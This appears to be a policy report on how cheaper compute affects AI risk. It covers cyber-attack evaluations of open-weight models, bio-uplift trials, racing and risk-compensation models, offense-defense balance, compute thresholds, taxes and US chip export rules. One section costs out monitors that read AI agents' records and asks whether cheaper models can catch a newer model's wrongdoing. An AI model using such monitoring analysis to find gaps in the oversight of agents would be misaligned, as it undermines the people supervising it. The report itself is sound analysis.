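If the frontier moves quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the leading US models completed 28.5. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The leading models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

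Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model that anyone can download can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. The test was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.

#### Why the lag is months and not years

Developers of leading open-weight models have far more than $1 million to spend. They can also train on the output of closed models, which makes catching up cheaper. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the general index in January 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, although Epoch calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

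The lag could grow if closed developers make this kind of copying harder or Chinese developers lose access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months, citing tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and a report that Zhipu has delayed its releases. This is a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days shows no such widening in general capability by early December. A few well-funded companies now largely determine how soon everyone else gets a capability, so changes in their access to chips or willingness to publish would matter more than the budgets of small developers.

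### Models that run on consumer hardware

Smaller models lag further behind the frontier, but they are improving quickly too. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year.

A tenfold reduction in parameters can decide whether a model fits on a personal computer. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 300 billion parameters needs about 150 gigabytes of memory, while one with 30 billion needs about 15, which a good laptop has. A score of 35 per cent is modest, though, as the best model in the data scored 52 per cent. Many developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, so real usefulness may have improved less than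 the scores.

Puri then estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need. He based each simulated campaign on a real case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about the Brexit referendum, or an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the work needed to generate each piece on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. He varied assumptions such as the length of the posts. Nearly all the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a high-end Mac. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimate.

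These results show that the price of compute would not stop such campaigns, but the campaigns could still fail. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this. He cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. That would fit a ceiling on how persuasive short political messages can be. But someone running a campaign also needs convincing accounts and a list of targets.

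### Will weapons-capable AI become cheap by default?

The access effect implies that if training keeps getting cheaper, more groups will be able to afford a model that gives expert help with biological or cyber weapons. On this argument, such models will spread unless governments prevent it.

As costs fall, more developers can afford to train dangerous models, which gives thieves more targets. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets its capabilities without paying to train it. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 6 per cent with three developers and 64 per cent with 50. Once people have shared a stolen model, nobody can reliably delete it. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later.

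Encryption is a partial precedent. Governments could restrict it while only large institutions had computers powerful enough to run it. By the 1990s, home computers could run it too, and encryption software spread despite export controls. That turned out well for most people because encryption mainly protects its users, but a tool that mainly helped attackers could have spread in the same way.

The argument is convincing about the cost of compute, but a lack of skills or data may still limit who can build a weapon. Training a large model takes skilled engineers, and Pilz and colleagues stress that buying chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Specialised data could also be a barrier if a dangerous capability requires it and only a few organisations hold it. Better algorithms lower the data barrier over time, because they often let a model learn from fewer examples.

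A shortage of talent or data stops people from training a model, but not from running one that they have stolen or that someone else has published. Physical barriers remain, since making a pathogen requires a laboratory, equipment and biological materials, as both Pilz and colleagues and Puri point out. It also requires practical skill, much of which people learn by doing the work.

These physical barriers hardly apply to cyberattacks. An attacker needs only a computer and a target, and the model can carry out many of the steps itself, as Kimi K3 did in the simulated network. The prediction that weapons will be cheap by default is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

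### Does a model make up for missing laboratory skill?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI language models help novices perform laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The study randomly assigned participants either to use AI language models or to rely on the internet without them.

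Only 5.2 per cent of participants with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, or about four or five people in each group. This difference could easily have arisen by chance. The participants didn't have to buy the models or find a laboratory, so neither the price of AI nor a lack of equipment explains why so few succeeded.

The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

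The trial is good evidence that access to mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all, because with so few successes, even a true doubling of the completion rate would probably have gone unnoticed. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who might need help with only one or two difficult steps.

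Newer models may help beginners more, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 score higher on general tests than the leading closed models of mid-2025. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether beginners' success has risen too. The new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the original, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

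## Does cheaper compute help safety and defence as much as it adds risk?

Cheaper compute lowers the cost of both protection and attack, but the two effects need not cancel out. Competing developers may use the savings to build more capable systems and neglect safety. People who defend software can gain more than attackers, but only if they find nearly all of its flaws and fix them quickly. Most of the support for these claims comes from mathematical models whose results depend on quantities that are hard to measure.

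### How competing developers use cheaper compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers racing to build a powerful new AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

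$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *p* is performance, and *X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety. The constants *A* and *B* set how productive that compute is. The exponents α and β set how fast the results grow with compute, so at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result. The variable *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer uses more compute for safety.

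A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. In the main version of the model, each developer might cause a disaster independently, and σ is the chance that none of them does. With compute at price *r*, each developer tries to maximise:

$$\text{payoff} = \sigma q - (1-\sigma)\,d - r\,(X_s + X_p)$$

The winner gains 1, and every developer loses *d* if there is a disaster. Jensen and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choices.

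If the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller. This is because a developer that multiplies both kinds of spending by *c* multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by *c* to the power α − θβ. When θ is greater than α/β, that exponent is negative, so buying more compute and dividing it as before makes the developer's system less safe.

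The next table applies these equations to two identical developers. The values are illustrative and don't come from the paper: α and β are both 0.5, *A* is 10, *B* is 1, and each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning.

| θ | Chance of disaster at a compute price of 1 | Chance of disaster at a compute price of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
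| 2 | 7% | 11% |

Only the change within each row is meaningful, because θ also affects how safe a system is at a given level of performance. A tenfold price cut reduces the risk by about a quarter in the first row and raises it by about half in the last.

There is little evidence about the real value of θ. It could be low, or even negative, for products such as self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that drives well but often crashes. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be helpful and harmless improve with size at a similar rate to models trained only to be helpful, but this is weak evidence about systems capable enough to cause a disaster.

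#### When one developer pays less

Developers don't all pay the same price for compute. Cloud companies, for example, give discounts to AI developers they work with.

In the model, a small discount on compute for one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop racing and spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. A developer that wanted ever more capable systems for their own sake would have less reason to stop racing.

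With moderate discounts, it matters which developer benefits. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the compute price for either of two developers, one of which was twice as good at turning compute into performance. If θ was high, helping the stronger developer was safer than helping the weaker one, because the stronger one faced less pressure to cut corners. At the highest values of θ, however, giving no discount was safest. If θ was low, helping the stronger developer was worse, because the weaker one neglected safety to keep up.

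Compute discounts for careful developers don't reliably improve safety. If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, a discount for that developer can lead the rival to take more risks. For many parameter values in the model, giving the discount to the less careful developer is safer.

#### What the results depend on

The result about multiplying both kinds of spending by *c* follows exactly from the equations. Jensen and colleagues checked the claims about how competitors behave by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They describe these claims as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

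Jensen and colleagues also assume in their model that compute is the only input and that safety grows smoothly with the compute used for it. They acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales than on how performance does. If safety depends mainly on a few researchers having good ideas, cheaper compute will help performance more than safety.

An analysis that assumes a fixed number of developers leaves out the new ones that cheaper compute lets in. If each developer has an independent 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is about 90 per cent with two developers and 77 per cent with five. Cheaper compute could therefore raise total risk even if it made every existing developer somewhat safer.

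### When safety gains lead to more dangerous systems

A developer without rivals may also give up part of a safety gain. When something becomes safer, people sometimes use it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no such effect.

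Trammell (2024), in *notes on risk compensation*, applied the idea to a single AI developer that chooses how capable a system to deploy. *C* is the system's capability, measured by how much the developer values it, and *S* is the amount of safety work. The chance that the system causes no catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer maximises:

$$\text{expected value} = e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

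A catastrophe has a value of zero, and *k* is the value of carrying on without the system. The developer's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or zero if *k* is larger than *S*. More safety work (a higher *S*) therefore leads the developer to choose a more capable system.

In the following example, safety work doubles from 10 to 20. The last column shows the chance of survival if the developer had kept its old system.

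| Offset | *k* | Highest useful capability | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Survival with the old system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial | 5 | 8 | 5 → 8 | 61% → 67% | 78% |
| Full | 0 | No limit | 10 → 20 | 37% → 37% | 61% |
| More than full | 5 | No limit | 5 → 15 | 61% → 47% | 78% |

In the last row, the developer has something to lose, so it starts with a fairly modest system. Better safety removes its reason to hold back, and it builds a system so much more capable that the risk rises. The first row has the same developer, but extra capability is of no use to it beyond a certain limit. The developer stops at that limit, so part of the safety gain remains.

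Trammell uses aeroplanes to illustrate both outcomes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

Risk compensation therefore depends on how much safety concerns are holding developers back. In 2024, Trammell thought these concerns hardly limited AI developers, which would leave little restraint to relax, but expected this to change as systems became more powerful. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, which suggests that this change may have begun. Trammell takes no position on how large risk compensation is for AI.

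Cheaper compute resembles an increase in *S* because a developer can run more safety tests on the same budget. But it also makes capability cheaper to produce, which Trammell's model leaves out. Including this effect would give the developer another reason to build a more capable system. The greater capability may take time to offset the safety gain, so a developer could be safer in the months after a price cut than later.

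### What testing and monitoring cost

Defenders can use the same cheap models as attackers. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks cost at most about $85 each in tokens, and a company could rehearse an attack on its own network for about the same price. It would also need staff to set up the test and fix any weaknesses found.

The cost of monitoring an agent depends on how often the monitor reads the agent's record. In the earlier example, an agent that rereads its growing record at each of 20 steps processes 210,000 input tokens. A second model that reads the finished record once processes 20,000, which adds about 10 per cent to the cost of input at the same price per token, but the agent may already have done damage by then. A monitor that rereads the record after every step could catch a problem earlier, but it would double the cost of input. If the monitor's tokens cost a tenth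 as much as the agent's, the added cost falls to about 1 per cent for a single reading and 10 per cent for rereading after every step.

These costs are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out output and discounts for text that a model has recently processed. They still show that monitoring doesn't become a smaller share of the bill when token prices fall across the board, because the monitor's price has to fall faster than the agent's. It might, since the price of a fixed capability has fallen quickly while many users have kept paying for the newest models. The saving depends on whether an older, cheaper model can reliably detect what a newer one is doing wrong.

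### How the advantage can pass from attackers to defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random:

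$$\text{expected zero days} = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws. In the last column, the defender never finds more than 10, however many the attacker finds.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days if the defender finds as many | Zero days if the defender finds only 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
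| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

When an attacker and a defender each search software for flaws only a little, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days, the flaws the defender doesn't know about. Once each has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has already found more and more of the flaws the attacker discovers. Cheaper compute could therefore make software less secure for some years and more secure after that.

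Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An attacker can break through a thinly held border by concentrating troops at one point, but a large enough army can defend every point. In both models, the defender can eventually cover every way in, and the attacker then gains almost nothing.

In some contests, more attacks get through even when attack and defence grow at the same rate. Suppose each defensive missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying an incoming one. If each side fires 10, one attacking missile gets through on average, and if each side fires 100, ten get through. Fraud filters may work similarly, since sending ten times as many messages through the same filter means ten times as many reach a victim. Biology could be worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent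 that someone designed with a weaker one.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders of software currently gain more, and Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. But this simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders eliminate every flaw they find.

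#### AI systems may have no final list of flaws

The flaws in an AI system include every prompt, document or conversation that makes it misbehave. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied whether repeated testing and repair can cover them all. If there are *N* possible attacks, and each one that still works has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round of testing, then:

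$$\text{chance that any attack still works after } t \text{ rounds} \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If each round of testing has a 1 per cent chance of covering any given attack, about 1,380 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of covering all of 10,000 possible attacks. Covering a million possible attacks with the same certainty would take about 1,840 rounds, only a third more. Cheaper compute helps because testers can afford more rounds or broader tests in each one.

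The proof of this guarantee assumes that every repair works and that every later update preserves it. In practice, the second assumption often fails because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The list of possible attacks can also keep growing, for example when a developer lets the model read longer texts. Testing may then eventually stop any particular attack, but another can still work at any given time.

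### When both sides get faster

A defender who will eventually find every flaw can still lose if attackers get there first. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled this race. Each flaw stays open until defenders discover it, wait for a repair team to become free and finish the repair. Meanwhile, attackers who know about the flaw attract others. In their main model, the average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if:

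$$\text{growth rate of attackers} < \text{discovery rate} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{growth rate of attackers} < \text{spare repair capacity}$$

The discovery rate is one divided by the average time defenders take to find a flaw. Spare repair capacity is the number of flaws a team can repair each month minus the number of new flaws that appear each month.

Cosandal and colleagues found that speeding up attack and defence by the same factor can make defenders lose. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5 a month and have spare capacity for 3 repairs a month. Each active attacker attracts 3 others a month, and attackers leave at a rate of 2 a month, so their number grows at a rate of 1. Defenders are ahead at these speeds because their discovery rate and their spare repair capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate.

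AI then doubles the discovery rate, the number of repairs the team can do and the rate at which attackers attract others. The discovery rate rises to 3, but the growth rate of attackers, which is arrivals minus departures, rises from 3 − 2 = 1 to 6 − 2 = 4. A few flaws then stay hidden long enough to attract so many attackers that the average is infinite. Defenders would stay ahead if attackers also left twice as fast, so the outcome depends on which rates AI increases.

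Real attackers are limited in number and lose interest. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the number of attacks can't grow without limit. Both versions are theoretical, with rates that aren't estimated from real attacks. Still, the paper gives defenders with a fixed budget a useful rule, which is to keep the discovery rate equal to spare repair capacity. Spending cheap compute only on finding flaws would break that rule.

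### What cheap compute doesn't fix

#### Human review

Even a very accurate monitor can create a lot of work for human reviewers. If it wrongly flags one run in 1,000, a company with a million runs a month gets 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 83 hours, or half of one person's working month. With ten times as many runs, the company needs about five full-time reviewers. A second model could sort the alarms first, but it would dismiss some real ones.

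METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows the same problem on a larger scale. The AI agents' analysis was often unreliable, so people had to check it, and more compute would not have removed that need.

#### Slow repairs

Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run attacks on recently disclosed flaws. The first real break-in came in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Defenders didn't have to find the flaws, which were already public, but many organisations would need more than four hours just to test and install an update.

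Repairs also take much longer as a team nears full capacity. In Cosandal and colleagues' queueing model, a team that can repair 10 flaws a week and receives 8 takes an average of half a week to fix each one, including the wait. If it receives 9.5, the average rises to two weeks. Above 10, the backlog grows without limit. Cheap tools that send the team more reports could therefore delay urgent repairs, unless AI also helps to write and test the fixes.

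#### Victims who can't pay

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders gain from investing more only if companies actually invest. In the last column of the zero-day table, which shows a company that doesn't, the number of zero days rises from 9 to 90 as the attacker's discoveries rise from 10 flaws to 100, and the defender never recovers.

A small firm may stay vulnerable even when scanning its software costs almost nothing, because it has nobody to understand the results or replace an old system. Some organisations could afford protection but choose not to buy it. In Majumdar and Chavan's model of security spending, a defender under some conditions serves its own interests best by paying neither to find flaws nor to fix them. That choice may suit a company whose customers would bear most of the losses from a break-in.

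## Can governments limit risk through the price or supply of compute?

Governments can decide which AI developers to supervise based on how much compute they use, and can make compute scarcer for particular buyers. There is no direct evidence yet that either approach has reduced harm. As training gets more efficient, developers can build increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed legal compute threshold. A tax on compute would fall mostly on harmless uses. The US export rule of November 2026 may have pushed chip prices up in China and down elsewhere, but both changes began before the rule.

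### Thresholds for training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets it at 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above this level could pose risks to society as a whole, so its developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

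In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that month, used the same threshold to restrict exports of the weights of some closed models. The government never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10^26 threshold in 2024, but the state passed SB 53, a different law with the same threshold, a year later.

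In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several reasons for regulating AI by compute. Developers can't train a large model without it, and they can estimate how much they'll need before they start, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Regulators can check the figure afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

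Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a training compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and updating the threshold over time. They don't claim that training compute measures danger precisely.

#### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, the amount needed after *t* years is:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

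If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched with about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. The table compares this with the threefold yearly gain that older studies support and the 16-fold gain at the low end of Scher's estimate. The last column shows how much compute it would take with today's methods to match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years from now.

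| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years for a model that needs 10^25 today | What 10^25 operations will be worth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| × 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| × 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| × 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

Some strong models are already below the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

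Lowering the threshold would catch such models, but it would also cover many small developers. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a run of 2.8 × 10^23 operations costs about $460,000, which a university group could afford. The regulator would have to check all the extra models, most of which would be harmless.

The compute used for training has been growing about fourfold a year, so more models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year, even as some capable models stay below it. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to watch only the frontier, but lower it to follow a particular dangerous capability.

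A different problem with thresholds in dollars is that they exempt larger and larger models as compute gets cheaper. The final version of the vetoed California bill covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today. If computing per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the same run will cost $45 million in two years, well below the bill's threshold.

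#### Capability gained after training

A training threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a model. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, processing the 100 million tokens allowed in AISI's simulated network attack takes roughly 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Adding a user's inference to the training compute would therefore barely change the total, even when the extra inference makes an attack succeed.

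The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and if the developer has already published the weights, new duties can't remove the copies people have downloaded.

Compute thresholds are a reasonable way to find the developers most likely to discover a dangerous new capability. They do much less to limit its spread, because others can train a model with the same capability for less, or download one.

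### Taxes and public subsidies

A tax on compute raises the break-even value of an AI activity, so the activities that were only just worth running stop.

A 50 per cent tax on compute would raise the break-even value of a run with $0.10 of compute and $0.05 of other costs from $0.15 to $0.20, or by a third. If the other costs were $5.00, the break-even value would rise by only 1 per cent. The tax would therefore discourage cheap automated activities much more than those that need a lot of human work. It might stop a spam campaign that makes small profits, but it would have little effect on the romance scammers in Taipei, who allegedly took about $1,400 per victim.

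#### Why harmless users would pay

The tax office can measure how much compute a customer uses far more easily than what it is for. Economists have a standard formula for the best single tax rate when harm differs between uses:

$$t^* = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here *h* is the harm to other people per dollar of compute in use *i*, and *r* is how much that use shrinks when the tax rises slightly. Suppose 1 per cent of compute goes to fraud that does $50 of damage per dollar of compute, and the rest is harmless. If every use shrinks by the same percentage, the best tax rate is 50 per cent. If fraudsters respond only a fifth as strongly as other users, it is about 10 per cent. In both cases, harmless users pay almost all of the tax.

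A government could refund the tax on compute that operators use for testing and monitoring. This would make testing and monitoring cheaper relative to the runs being checked. But operators would have a reason to label ordinary use as monitoring, so auditors would have to verify how the compute was used. With that information, the government could often act against harmful uses directly, without taxing everyone else.

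#### Who bears the tax when chips are scarce

Sellers don't always pass a tax on. For a small tax, the share that users pay is:

$$\text{users' share} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{supply}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{supply}}+\varepsilon_{\text{demand}}}$$

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, users pay two thirds of a compute tax. When the stock of chips is fixed and fully rented, the supply elasticity is close to zero and chip owners pay almost all of the tax. They still rent out every chip, so total use doesn't fall. During the shortage of 2026, a compute tax might have done little at first except reduce the profits of chip owners. Later it would have discouraged some of them from buying more chips.

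Even if users paid the whole of a 50 per cent tax, falling prices would offset it within two to three months. This assumes that the price of completing a standard test at a fixed score keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as it has in the past. Use would still be lower than without the tax, but governments would have to keep raising the tax rate to hold the price steady.

The closest real example of a compute tax is a 25 per cent US tariff introduced in January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it covers a very narrow class of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and exempts imports for US data centres and many other domestic uses. Since most American users don't pay the tariff, it can't show how a general compute tax would affect them.

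#### Public compute programmes

Some governments make compute cheaper for chosen users. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, for example, gives researchers free access to AI computing. Unlike a tax, such programmes increase AI use, but the government can favour research on safety or defence and refuse projects that look dangerous.

Subsidies can also raise the price of compute for everyone else. If a government takes 2 per cent of a fixed stock of chips for its own programme, and other users' demand has an elasticity of 0.5, the rent they pay for chips rises by about 4 per cent. The effect on safety depends partly on who gets the compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a discount for a careful developer can lead its rival to take more risks.

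### The US export rule of November 2026

The US government has long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, already required a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent the chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to limit such rentals, which it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing controls through remote access (BIS, 2026).

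#### What the rule requires

Suppliers now need a US licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips.

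This is still a lot of compute. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would complete roughly 10^25 operations in a year, which is the EU's threshold. They could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might be able to rent more by using several unconnected sites.

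Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one too, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule doesn't ban these sales (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS will consider each application separately. But if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, its supplier has to assume the sale needs a licence.

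Much about the rule was still unsettled in early December. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS was accepting comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable. Gibson Dunn (2026) had argued about an earlier export measure that making chip sales depend on who later rents the computing power comes close to the limit of BIS's authority. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote.

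US policy has also changed direction within a year. With its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began to judge each case separately.

#### How one rule can raise and lower prices

Suppose data centres outside China have 100 units of compute. Chinese customers rent 20 and everyone else rents 80, all at the same price. A new rule then limits Chinese customers to 5 units, so the owners need to find other customers for the remaining 15.

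If demand has an elasticity of 1 in both groups, rents for customers outside China have to fall by 16 per cent for them to take 95 units. Chinese customers would be willing to pay four times the old rent for each of their 5 units. The rule has moved compute from one group to the other, but all 100 units are still in use. Total use would fall only later, if lower rents discouraged companies from building data centres.

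Some evidence from outside China is consistent with this. As B300 rental prices on the Liquid Compute index fell from $7.72 an hour to $7.19 in November, the index company's chief executive told Bloomberg that Asian data centres were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers. Mint, citing CNBC, reports talks over the sale of thousands of B300s after 16 November, and one marketplace's president linked the new listings directly to the rule.

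But The Business Times also reports that B300 rents were already falling during October, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. A separate set of prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, about 50 per cent above the Liquid Compute figure. That price had dropped by 5.7 per cent in a week, while rents for the B200, H100 and H200 had risen. The difference would make sense if Chinese customers had mostly been renting B300s, but one week's price changes could easily have other causes.

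#### Grey-market prices in China

Traders in China sell restricted chips on a grey market, outside Nvidia's authorised channels. The table shows their asking prices for a server with eight B300 chips.

| Date in 2026 | Asking price in China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
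| October | About $2.8 million (roughly 20 million yuan) | Downing |
| Late November | About 22 million yuan ($3 million) | Freedom Bunker |

The first three prices come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. The fourth comes from the Financial Times, as reported in Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). The last comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which adds that the price had stayed at that level for several weeks, so most of the increase came before the rule.

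Nvidia's own policies are another possible cause. In the summer, the company reportedly began requiring cloud providers that signed new contracts to get at least 51 per cent of their revenue from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the rule came out, Nvidia also reportedly asked its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

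These are only asking prices. 财经杂志 describes a would-be trader who joined forty or fifty people outside a Shenzhen hotel where owners of B300s were supposed to be staying. Everyone he asked was a middleman like himself, and after two months he hadn't completed a sale. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

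Nvidia B300 servers cost much more in China than in the United States, though the size of the gap is uncertain. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) compares prices of $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Freedom Bunker gives US prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the gap much smaller. At late-November US rental rates, $3 million would cover eight B300s running continuously for about six years, so a Chinese company that could freely rent chips abroad would have little reason to buy at that price.

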